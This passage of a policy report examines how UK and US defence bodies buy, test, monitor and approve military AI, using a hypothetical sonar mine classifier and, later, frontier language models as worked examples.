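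CSIS recommends standard clauses for each kind of AI asset. Above a set threshold, suppliers would also have to:

- leave a copy of the training data, model and settings with a neutral third party, an arrangement known as escrow;
- give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing the service or materially changing it;
- provide the tools and documents needed to move the model elsewhere;
- disclose any outside models and components, and the countries where the system runs.

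Escrow helps only if the copy is complete and current. The navy could test this by having the third party install the classifier from its copy and run it on some of the trial recordings. Small suppliers may resist handing over their most valuable property, and CSIS acknowledges that some of them depend on keeping it. A navy could often settle for the right to run, test and keep using the classifier without owning it.

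New clauses will also not cover many systems if teams use them only in contracts labelled "AI". In *Defence*, a ministerial written answer to Parliament, Pollard (2026) counted two AI contracts since July 2024 but added that many others contain elements of AI.

In the Ministry of Defence's June letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), defence leaders said they would look to create a modular way of buying AI that avoids dependence on one vendor. In December the government announced the first two winners of a scheme to support British AI companies (Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026)). One winner, Arondite, has £3.1 million to let the armed forces swap models without changing the systems around them, according to Military Technologies' *First Sovereign AI procurement contracts go to Arondite and Doubleword*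 (2026), an article drafted by AI. Easy swapping would make a customer less dependent on its supplier, but the old model's test results would not apply to its replacement.

### The AI Model Arena

The DAIC has built a platform where suppliers can show what their models do before anyone signs a large contract. It developed the AI Model Arena with the British company Advai and a government investment fund, following earlier Royal Navy work that compared several suppliers' models side by side. Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* and an account by Advai's Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, describe the process:

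1. The military customer chooses a task, such as detecting objects in images, and Advai helps to design tests for it.
2. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once.
3. Every model takes the same tests of performance, reliability, robustness and security.
4. The results go on a leaderboard, and suppliers receive feedback.
5. The most promising models go forward to the ministry's innovation programmes, with fuller testing before deployment.

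Fawcett calls a system reliable if it behaves consistently in normal conditions, robust if it does so in unusual ones, and secure if it does so under attack. For a sonar classifier, performance might be the share of mines it finds. Testers could then check reliability on ordinary recordings, robustness in a heavy swell, and security against a coating meant to hide the mine.

The result helps the ministry decide which suppliers to investigate further, but it is not approval to use a model, because the best of many scores is partly luck. Suppose 100 suppliers each submit a classifier that misses 2 mines in 100, twice what the navy allows. If each classifier is tested on 299 mines and the results are independent, there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one will miss no more than one mine. That classifier would appear to meet the navy's limit, so the navy should test the top scorer again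 on new mines.

The Arena went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* announced a competition in September for software that helps swarms of drones recognise objects on land. The sponsor was a new taskforce with £100 million to speed up the military use of AI (Ministry of Defence's *Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce (TF RAID)*). Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy of the tender on a commercial site, lists the tender's value as £2.5 million. The first stage was due to end on 11 October. In the second, the remaining suppliers were to work with military users on more representative data until the end of October. A third stage is due in early 2027.

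No results appear to be public, so it is too early to tell whether buyers choose better models through the Arena than from written bids. CSIS wants permanent funding for the Arena, a published plan of future competitions and a defined way to use its results as a baseline for monitoring models in service.

### Model cards and outside assurers

The Ministry of Defence requires a record of known weaknesses for every model intended for real-world use, and the model card can hold this record. The sonar classifier's card should give the version number, separate results for sand and gravel, and the 4 mines it missed in deep water. An overall figure such as "99 per cent accurate" would not help a navy decide whether to retrain the classifier.

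CSIS reports that teams across UK defence now use the DAIC's template for these cards. But the supplier provides much of the content, so the navy needs a way to check it. The Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security* combines a broader system card with contract clauses that require suppliers to be open about their systems. The card also needs revising whenever the classifier changes. The DAIC's handbook treats assurance as a repeated cycle, according to Burges Salmon.

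CSIS proposes that the ministry buy testing, model validation and monitoring directly from accredited outside firms, under contracts separate from the one for the AI system. An assurer hired this way has less reason to please the supplier, but the supplier's contract must still give the assurer access. CSIS also wants the DAIC to publish the minimum assurance required at each of the ministry's five risk levels. Firms that hold a civilian certificate could then qualify for defence work by meeting some additional requirements.

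In its June letter, the ministry said it would explore with the UK's AI Security Institute how to quickly evaluate "any model, from any supplier for any task". Quickly evaluating a sonar model would still depend on already having enough sonar recordings of mines.

### How the American software route handles AI

American programme offices face a similar gap between policy and practice. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026), a paper from Purdue University, examines the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. It uses two invented programmes. One combines camera images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator. The other is conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights.

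Lugo and Davis followed both programmes through five planning tasks: obtaining data, planning tests, securing and tracing each release, maintaining the system, and arranging human oversight. For each task, they identified the documents a team must write and rated the official guidance on their contents as explicit, partial or absent. The flight planner served as a control, because thin guidance for it as well would have suggested a general weakness in the pathway.

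The guidance was generally adequate for the flight planner. For the targeting system, Lugo and Davis rated it explicit on testing and partial on the other four tasks. They found no clear minimum requirements for label quality or for recording where training data came from. Teams also had no threshold for retraining and no baseline for detecting drift, the gradual loss of performance as conditions change. One danger is that a team treats a retrained model as an ordinary software update and skips the checks on its performance.

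The good rating for testing depends on supplementary guidance from the CDAO, whose current status is unclear. But Lugo and Davis do not list Manual 5000.101, which requires test plans to state when and how often developers retrain a model, so teams may have slightly more direction on retraining than the study suggests.

One author did all the rating because only he had direct experience of defence acquisition, and another expert might have given different ratings. The study also stops at the planning phase and examines no real programme or contract. It is good evidence that the written rules have gaps, but a capable team could fill them. Lugo and Davis recommend a branch of the pathway for AI, with plans that define what triggers monitoring, retraining, a return to an earlier version and a new authorisation.

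### Updating the classifier

British rules are fairly clear about testing an update. The team must test old behaviour as well as new, partly to catch "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model loses one ability while learning another. It must also involve users in testing a retrained system and show that performance holds up after a substantive change to the equipment, such as a new processor or operating system.

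The ministry says less about when an update needs a new approval. CSIS suggests a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating domain. Material changes, such as a new model design, a new domain or a different level of risk, would go through the full approval process. The table applies this distinction to the mine-hunting vessel.

| Change | Tests | New approval? |
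|---|---|---|
| New processor, same classifier | Replay the trial recordings and compare the outputs | No, if they match |
| Retraining on new recordings from approved waters | Replay the trial recordings, add new mines and involve operators | Faster route, if it passes |
| Extension to mud | Test 299 mines on mud and repeat the tests on sand and gravel | Yes |
| Another supplier's classifier | Run the full trial | Yes |
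| Classifier may declare a route clear by itself | Test the new procedure | Yes, although the software is the same |

The condition "if it passes" matters because CSIS sorts updates mainly by what the supplier did, not by how the new version performs. Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier to recognise cylindrical mines seen end-on. The new version finds them but misses 3 of the 299 mines on gravel, all of which the old version found. The navy should then refuse the faster route, however routine the retraining was.

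The old recordings are useful for this comparison as long as the supplier has never trained on them, though they lose some value with each reuse. Testing every update on new mines would be impractical, since monthly updates would take 7,176 mines a year. The navy could group routine updates into one or two releases a year, test each release on new mines, and use the old recordings to check urgent fixes. It should also keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

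### Monitoring without the right answers

The Ministry of Defence requires teams to monitor both the operating environment and the AI's performance at an appropriate rate. The vessel's instruments can monitor much of the environment by recording depth, speed and waves. Performance is harder to monitor because nobody at sea knows how many mines the classifier has missed.

Counting the classifier's flags barely helps to show whether it is missing mines. On the seabed with 10 mines among 5,000 objects, it raises about 110 flags, of which about 10 are on mines. If it missed every mine, it would still raise about 100 flags, and the total often varies by 10 through chance alone. A jump to 300 flags would be a useful warning that something had changed, such as the type of seabed.

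For important or risky decisions, the ministry says an expert should also check the AI's output. An expert who looks only at flagged objects will never see a missed mine. Spot checks on the rest help little, because even if the classifier began missing 1 mine in 5, inspecting 100 unflagged objects at random would have only a 4 per cent chance of finding a missed mine.

The navy can get better evidence by laying inert mines at known positions and sending the vessel over them. Suppose it tests the vessel on 20 mines a month and the results are independent. The table compares two rules for raising an alert.

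| Alert after | Average wait if the miss rate rises to 5 in 100 | Average time between false alerts at 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 1.6 months | 5.5 months |
| Two or more misses in a month | 3.8 months | About 5 years |

The first rule is probably better for a vessel that clears the way for other ships, because a delayed alert could lead to the loss of a ship, which is worse than having to investigate a false alert. Neither rule would reveal a weakness against mines that differ from the inert ones.

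Searching each strip twice, at right angles, provides another check. If the first pass finds 40 mines that divers confirm, and the second finds only 38 of them, the second pass missed about 5 per cent. The true figure is probably higher, because mines that both passes miss are not counted.

The contract should state in advance what happens after an alert. CSIS recommends agreeing on the conditions that prompt a decision on retraining, such as signs of drift, reports from operators or a change in the environment, and naming who decides. It would give routine decisions to the RAISO, but the RAISO may oversee many projects and be far from the vessel. The navy could let the commander immediately stop relying on the classifier and leave decisions on retraining to the RAISO.

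All this costs money long after delivery. Contracts too often treat monitoring as optional, so CSIS wants each one to include a protected budget for monitoring, evaluation and retraining throughout the system's life. For the mine-hunting vessel, that budget would have to cover 240 mine placements a year and the divers to record them.

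## Who accepts the risk and who can waive a test

Once the navy has the evidence its contract entitles it to, someone has to read it and formally accept the remaining risk. In both the UK and the US, the more serious the risk, the more senior that person must be. Someone may also have the power to waive part of the testing. Whether they can do so depends largely on whether the law or only the department's own policy requires the test.

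### How the UK rates the risk

JSP 936 requires an overall risk rating for every use of AI that it covers. The rating combines impact with likelihood and determines who must approve the project.

| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
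| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, which can delegate the decision |

A project normally too cheap to need the committees' approval can still go to them, or even to ministers, because of its AI risk. Weapons that use AI, and novel or contentious uses of AI, get special attention. If the risk is high enough to need approval at the top of the ministry, the team must refer the project to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit. The ministry calls this an "ethical" risk rating, but its ethical principles include reliability, so the rating also covers failures such as a system missing a mine.

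The Ministry of Defence bases the rating on the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards. This is reasonable because a dangerous system with good safeguards may need less scrutiny than a mildly risky one with none. But a team that overestimates its safeguards will also get a lower rating and a more junior approver. Suppose the mine-hunting team counts on a second pass over every strip to cut the miss rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Two passes tend to miss the same difficult mines, so the real risk could be far higher than the rating indicates. Someone outside the project should check the safeguards before the rating determines who sees the evidence.

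The team must assess the risk at the start and again after any material change. If severe harm is occurring, or there is a catastrophic risk, it must halt development or use until it can manage the risk. An operational system that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of service for review. This last rule only works if someone notices the behaviour, and a classifier can miss mines without any sign that it has failed.

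### What a RAISO answers for

The RAISO's annual statement goes to the second permanent under secretary on behalf of the organisation's executive board, and an auditor must be able to check the evidence behind it. In its October 2025 report on the first statements, the Ministry of Defence describes the RAISO's role as "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical", which rules out both assuring and certifying individual systems.

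The directive is less clear about this. When a system moves from development into operational use, the RAISO of the receiving organisation "must understand and accept the risk of using the product". For the sonar classifier, the navy's RAISO would apparently have to accept a risk based on evidence that other people had judged. The two documents are consistent if the RAISO's acceptance means only that a competent person has examined the system and taken responsibility for it. The navy should record that person's name, because otherwise the people involved could each say after an accident that someone else had accepted the risk.

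A senior officer in charge of a project with "medium or high risk" AI must inform the RAISO, but the five-level scale does not use the words "medium" or "high". Two organisations could therefore apply the rule to different projects. The ministry recommends, but does not require, an ethics manager and an independent check for large projects and those with significant risk.

### American signatures

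In US programmes, accepting safety risks is separate from deciding to buy. Under Pentagon policy, who can accept a safety risk depends on its level under MIL-STD-882E. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks, the executive in charge of a group of programmes can accept serious risks, and the service's top acquisition official can accept high risks. A representative of the users must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk.

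The planned amount of use can change who has to sign. Suppose each clearance by the mine-hunting vessel carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that a missed mine will sink a ship. Over 10 clearances, the chance is about 1 in 10,000, which is "remote" on the standard's example scale. Because the accident would be catastrophic, the risk is classed as serious. Over 200 clearances, the chance rises to about 1 in 500, which is "occasional", and the risk becomes high. If a programme plans for 10 clearances but carries out 200, the wrong person will have accepted the risk.

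The middle tier of executives is also changing. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems. A manager responsible for many similar vessels could spot the same fault in several of them, but would also be under pressure to deliver them all.

DOT&E has a role in the second decision, whether to buy in quantity. Its independence comes from Title 10 of the US Code. The President appoints the director with the Senate's consent, and the director reports directly to the Secretary of Defense. A major programme cannot start its operational tests until the director has approved the test plan, including the adequacy of its funding. The programme also cannot go beyond a small first batch until Congress has received the director's report on whether the tests were adequate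 and the system was effective and suitable.

The director cannot veto the purchase. The Secretary can buy a system that did badly in testing, but only after Congress has seen the results. The Secretary can also send early units into service before testing is finished, and the director then reports on the test results so far.

These rules apply automatically only to the largest programmes. The director can choose to oversee smaller ones, which matters for AI because a classifier or a language model subscription costs far less than a warship. But each extra programme takes staff, and the law requires only "sufficient" staff, without specifying a number. In May 2025, Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94, and ended its contractor support. He justified this partly by saying that the law did not require some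 of the office's functions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The director may have little to report if the office has too few analysts, even though the statute protects the right to report.

### The extra review for autonomous weapons

Some weapons need a further approval under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive dates from 2012, and the latest public version is from January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Unless an exemption applies, such a weapon needs senior approval twice:

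1. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve it, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research and engineering, and the other two officials decide again.

The reviewers consider, among other things, whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and whether realistic tests support the claim that the weapon will work as intended. If machine learning changes how a system operates, the system has to be tested again. Exemptions from the review include some supervised weapons that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle.

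The navy's classifier would not need this review, because it only flags objects and the vessel is unarmed. Suppose the navy later adds small explosive charges that destroy mines. If an operator picks each mine, the vessel still does not meet the definition. If the software picks the mine and fires the charge by itself, the vessel probably does meet it, even though its classifier has not changed. The distinction is harder to apply when an operator approves forty recommendations a minute, because she formally approves each one but may not have time to judge it. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than rewriting them from scratch.

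In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review of the weapon. AGORA lists a provision that requires the department to notify Congress within 30 days after any such waiver. The notice must include the reason, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The provision appears to have become law in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026. Congress may therefore not learn of a waiver until after the weapon has been used in combat.

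### The January strategy and the Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed a strategy memorandum telling officials across the DoD to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). He also tells them to weigh risks as if the country were at war and to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing and certification, contracting, hiring and data sharing.

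The strategy sets up a Barrier Removal Board in the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth describes a team in the same office that has the same waiver power and can take remaining obstacles to the deputy secretary.

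That under secretary now holds several powers that could conflict. The office already approves developmental test plans for one class of major programmes. Since August 2025 it has also supervised the CDAO, which is in charge of responsible AI and used to report to the deputy secretary, according to the GAO. The under secretary receives the CDAO's monthly figures on how fast the strategy's leading projects deploy AI. The strategy's measures cover speed, usage and effect on the mission, but not how many tests the board has waived or how many failures followed. If the board sees only those measures, it will find it hard to tell useful requirements from pointless ones.

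The strategy also requires the CDAO to arrange for the latest AI models to be in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how many uses the DoD wants to test. Suppose testers prepare 299 questions for one use, and an expert needs half an hour to mark each answer. Four experts could finish the roughly 150 hours of marking in six or seven working days. Ten different uses would take them about 62 working days, but there are only about 21 working days in the 30-day period. The DoD could meet the target for a few well-prepared uses and add others as their tests finish. If it allowed every use on day 30, it would be relying on the previous model's test results for most of them.

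Another clause requires contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use". The DoD has good reason not to let a supplier decide in the middle of an operation which lawful missions it will support. But a lawful use can still fall outside the conditions in which anyone has tested the model. If the supplier's terms no longer limit use to those conditions, the DoD has to define and enforce the model's operating domain itself.

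### What Memorandum 11 adds

In June 2026, President Trump issued a broader order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. It supports faster adoption of AI but makes "assurance" one of its four pillars. The agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must carry out rigorous TEVV. The memorandum's definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, similar to the British rule on inputs from outside the operating domain.

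The most useful clause for testers requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can materially change an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Its main purpose is to stop companies from disabling or withdrawing a system. It also protects test results, because a supplier can't quietly replace the tested model.

The order gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, which he must now review every year. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September and that the directive lacked specific testing protocols for AI. No new version appears to be public. The order also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI to the White House. Those methods don't appear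 to be public either, and the order lets the government keep some of them secret.

The order sets no pass marks, so two agencies could both claim rigorous testing after doing very different amounts of work. It also creates no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, accuses the order of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The order is stronger on testing than that criticism suggests, since it rules out the view that testing is only an obstacle. Its effect depends on what the unpublished methods require.

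### What only Congress can change

In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress also required the DoD to form a team by June 2026 to oversee the assessment of its AI models, and to have a common assessment framework by June 2027. The 30-day target has applied since January 2026, so the DoD may deploy new models for about 17 months before it has the framework.

The table shows where the main American duties come from.

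| Duty | Source | Who can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing of a major programme before full production | Statute | Congress |
| Live-fire testing | Statute | The Secretary of Defense, by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical |
| Common framework for assessing AI models | Statute | Congress |
| Rigorous testing of national security AI | Memorandum 11 | The President |
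| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 | The deputy secretary, in urgent cases |
| Tests specific to AI | Manual 5000.101 | DOT&E for programmes it oversees, and apparently the Barrier Removal Board |

The law mostly protects tests of large, expensive equipment. Tests designed for learned components, such as testing on data withheld from the developers, come from policy. A navy that bought its uncrewed vessels as a major programme would have to test them at sea with an ordinary crew before full production, whatever the board decided. But the board could apparently excuse the programme from checking whether the test recordings had leaked into the training data. The sea trial would then have to reveal whether the classifier had memorised its answers.

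It is unclear whether the board can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons or only the deputy secretary can. The review is not required by statute, so on a literal reading the board could waive it, but the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. The duty to notify Congress covers waivers under the directive, and a lawyer might argue that it does not cover a waiver by the board. The DoD could settle this by adding a sentence when it publishes the new version.

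Congress could also settle whether the review can be waived. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the next defence authorisation act that would write the review into law, according to the Arms Control Association. Systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, and keep records of how they selected targets. DOT&E would have to make sure the systems work against enemies who adapt, and the DoD would keep a central record of failures and near misses. The draft does not appear to have become law. If it did, the board could no longer waive the review. DOT&E would take on this work with half its former staff.

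The UK's rules on military AI are almost entirely policy. The law still applies, including the duty under the Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol to review new weapons for legality, but it does not set performance thresholds such as how many mines a classifier must find. When a team tailors one of JSP 936's requirements, the public text names no official who must approve the change and does not require anyone to tell Parliament. In the US, a waiver for an autonomous weapon must come from a specified official and be reported to Congress, so a British team may be able to drop a requirement with much less notice.

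### The case for speed

Officials have a serious argument for moving faster, because each month of testing is another month in which soldiers fight with the old equipment. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Barrier Removal Board, says that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that he has also argued the department has historically used too little AI. The White House adds that rivals are deploying AI with little regard for human oversight.

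The argument is stronger for AI for two reasons. Models improve so quickly that a slow approval can leave troops with a version less capable and less robust than the one on public sale. Users can also report faults within days, and the strategy relies on this "continuous field experimentation" to improve systems faster than an enemy can adapt. The British ministry accepts part of this argument. Its RAISO report warns against using systems too soon, while they are unsafe, and too late.

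A calculation with invented figures shows when the argument works. Suppose crewed minehunting causes an average of 2 casualties a month in a war. An uncrewed vessel would cut this to 0.5 if it worked properly, but there is a 1 in 5 chance that it has a hidden flaw that would raise the figure to 6. Three months of testing would be certain to reveal any such flaw, and if it did, the navy would keep its old minehunters.

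- If the navy fields the vessel now, the average is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 6, or 1.6 casualties a month.
- If it tests first, the average is 2 a month for three months and then 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 2, or 0.8 a month.

Over a year, fielding the vessel now leads to 19.2 casualties, and testing it first leads to 13.2. But in a war that lasts less than four and a half months, fielding it now leads to fewer casualties. Doing so would not be reckless, because the untested vessel is still better on average than the equipment it replaces.

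The officials' case for fielding first is even stronger if sailors would discover the flaw during three months of use. The navy would then suffer 4.8 casualties in those months instead of 6, and afterwards would be in the same position as if it had tested, so fielding first would be better however long the war lasted.

The usefulness of field experimentation depends on whether users can see the system's errors. A staff officer who asks a language model to summarise a report can compare the two, and her complaints may improve the model sooner than a formal trial would. But a sailor cannot complain about a mine that the classifier never showed him, and users cannot report that a targeting tool misidentified a building if nobody goes back to find out who was inside. For errors like these, field experimentation mostly measures how much people like the system.

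The harm from delay also varies. In peacetime the old minehunters might cause no casualties, and three months of testing would then do little harm beyond the expense. An order to weigh every risk as if at war applies the wartime estimate of that harm to every decision. Officials could fairly reply that a war might start before the testing ends, but they should then multiply the wartime harm by the chance of that happening.

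*Governance as a "Blocker"* criticises the strategy for treating governance and speed as a straight trade-off, and for turning oversight from a baseline into an exception that officials can negotiate. The calculation supports the first criticism. If the navy had test recordings and staff ready and could finish testing in one month instead of three, testing first would be better in any war longer than six weeks. More testers would therefore give the officials much of the speed they want. Halving DOT&E's staff slows at least the programmes that still have to wait for its report.

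The second criticism is harder to assess, because some requirements should be removed. A rule that makes a team submit the same evidence to four offices adds months and finds no faults. The Barrier Removal Board could do a lot of good by removing such rules, but without a public list of its decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it has. Instead of waiving a test or waiting for its results, the navy could also field the vessel at once, use it only as a second check behind the crewed minehunters, and extend its role when the results arrive.

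### Too few people to do the checking

Neither country has many people to make these judgements. The DoD had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026, according to the GAO, and three people in its short-staffed responsible AI office. The armed services and agencies do most of the work, and the office was never meant to review every use itself. But it is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, and to help the services and agencies understand and follow the policy.

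The GAO's auditors also found that the forum where these organisations discuss problems had no defined roles, responsibilities or meeting frequency. They recommended that the CDAO fix this and address the shortage of staff, and suggested that Congress consider ordering the DoD to carry out earlier recommendations on AI.

British organisations report the same shortage. Every RAISO raised it in their statement for 2025, and the Ministry of Defence called the supply of suitably qualified and experienced people the most significant challenge. In some organisations, technical experts support the RAISO on top of their main jobs. This has worked for a few projects, but the ministry expects to need something more structured as the use of AI grows. It suggests placing responsible AI officers in individual units, where they could report incidents and pass problems up to the RAISO. More than half of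 the organisations have introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. That may help staff recognise a problem, but it does not teach them to judge technical questions, such as whether 299 sonar recordings are independent.

The ministry based its conclusion that governance matches the level of AI activity on these statements, which the organisations wrote about themselves. The published summary does not give the number of projects at each risk level or mention any project that an approver refused.

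Outside researchers are less positive. The January 2026 study of the assurance market by the Alan Turing Institute and Imperial College London, which drew on 15 interviews, found that a lack of in-house knowledge, staff and infrastructure for assurance was one of the most critical barriers to wider use of AI in British defence and security. So few interviews can't show how common the problem is, but the ministry's own organisations also report it, and they have little reason to exaggerate it.

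Cockburn and Farrow's review of JSP 936 suggests that more staff would not be enough. According to PulseAugur, their eight areas of difficulty include the adequacy of evidence, its management, the interaction between people and AI, and ethical considerations. They interpreted the directive's requirements and did not follow real projects, so their review can show where teams are likely to struggle but not how often they do. Hiring machine learning experts would not settle how much evidence is enough for a "moderate" risk, because the directive leaves that decision to the person who owns the risk.

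Both governments could make this easier to judge without revealing secrets. The UK could publish the number of projects at each rating and how many requirements teams have tailored. The US could publish how many tests the Barrier Removal Board has waived and how many of the systems involved later failed.

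## How armed forces test general-purpose models

Testers and approvers, already short of staff for systems like the sonar classifier, must now also assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies sell for many uses. The same language model may summarise reports for a planner and write software for an engineer. Armed forces have put such models into service quickly and have published far more about how much staff use them than about how well they work.

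### What is in service

On 1 May 2026 the DoD announced that eight companies had agreed to deploy AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies mainly supply chips or computing capacity, so an agreement does not necessarily add a new model.

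The DoD also said that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, in five months and had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Arroyo (2025) reported in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* that the platform opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for sensitive but unclassified work such as research and writing documents. The May announcement included no test results.

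Accounts of frontier models in combat come mostly from the press. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the 2026 Iran campaign. They cite a Washington Post article reporting that Claude helped to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They also cite Pentagon data for the campaign's total of 13,000 strikes, but that figure does not show how many strikes began with an AI recommendation.

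Official documents confirm the military's use of Claude only in general terms. A federal appeals court wrote in an April order that the DoD had used Claude since 2024 in connection with military operations (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). In February, Anthropic's chief executive had listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's military uses.

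If the press figure is right, it measures speed, not accuracy. If an analyst needs half an hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, the work of about 63 analysts in one eight-hour shift. Without knowing how many people checked the targets and how many targets they rejected, outsiders cannot tell whether the model improved the staff's choices or only sped them up.

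The UK is starting with a less dangerous use, cyber defence. The Ministry of Defence's *Programme Frontier*, a July 2026 notice to suppliers, describes a programme worth about £100 million to apply frontier AI across defence. The first contracts, worth about £8 million, are for tools that help staff defend the ministry's networks against cyber attacks. The ministry wants products it can use within months, and prefers trials in its live security centres or on live data copied into a separate environment. It does not want demonstrations on imitation systems.

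Under the draft criteria, bidders must show a measurable reduction in cyber risk. Live trials are a good way to test whether a tool copes with real data, but the reduction in risk will be hard to measure. If analysts detect more attacks once they have the tool, it may be working, or the enemy may be attacking more often. The ministry could stage harmless attacks without telling the analysts when, and compare the share they detect with and without the tool.

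### How a general-purpose model disrupts assurance

| Step | Sonar classifier | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Listed mines in stated waters | A different domain for each task |
| Training data | The navy can inspect them if the contract allows | The supplier rarely discloses them in full |
| Scoring | The classifier finds a mine or misses it | Many answers are acceptable, and experts may disagree |
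| New versions | One or two planned releases a year | Frequent replacements, on the supplier's timetable |

A good result on one task is weak evidence of a good result on another. Kane and Chaudhry cite HalluLens, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on which frontier models hallucinated, or stated falsehoods as fact, on roughly 27 to 85 per cent of short factual queries. The benchmark dates from early 2025, and newer models may do better. A model that does badly when it answers from memory might still summarise a document well, because the document supplies the facts. An average score over both tasks would not help someone who needs the model for only one of them.

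Undisclosed training data make published tests less trustworthy. Suppose 40 per cent of a benchmark's questions were in the training data, and the model answers all of those correctly but only 70 per cent of the rest. It scores 82 per cent (0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 70), and a buyer who cannot inspect the data has no way to correct the figure. Testers therefore need questions that no supplier has seen, and must write new ones as the old ones leak.

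New versions are a problem mainly because the supplier replaces the whole model. A Claude model running on a DoD system does not change by itself, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic trains a new model to replace it. The old model's test results therefore stay valid only while the DoD keeps using that model in the same way, and the 30-day deployment target gives testers little time to test the new one. Testers also have to repeat some tests when somebody changes a model's standing instructions or the documents it can search.

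### Testing one task at a time

Testers can make general-purpose models more manageable to assess by testing a specific task instead of the model as a whole. Suppose an army headquarters wants an assistant that reads up to 20 intelligence and supply reports and writes a one-page summary for its planning staff. This task is narrow enough for testers to define an operating domain. The domain might cover English reports of no more than ten pages each, with a named model, fixed instructions and no internet access. Recommending a target would fall outside it.

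The testers then need a test set. Experienced planners could assemble bundles of reports and list, before seeing any summary, the facts that a planner must not miss. A summary contains a serious error if, for example, it omits a reported bridge collapse, changes "may have collapsed" to "has collapsed", or invents a second bridge. Clumsy wording does not count as an error. Defining the errors in advance lets testers pass or fail an open-ended output.

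Under the zero-failure rule, the assistant must summarise 299 independent bundles without a serious error to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it makes one in no more than 1 summary in 100. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so running 30 bundles ten times each would show how consistent the assistant is. Those 300 runs could not replace the 299 independent bundles, because repeats of one bundle are not independent, just as sonar clips from one site are not.

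Expert grading adds an error of its own. If graders notice only 80 per cent of serious errors, an assistant that makes them in 1 summary out of 100 will appear to make them in 0.8 per cent. The required number of bundles becomes:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.8 × 0.01)

This comes to 373 instead of 299. Testers can estimate the 80 per cent by planting errors in some summaries and counting how many the graders find. They should also mix in summaries written by staff officers, without telling the graders which are which. Officers leave things out too, and the headquarters needs to know whether the assistant is worse than the people who do the job now.

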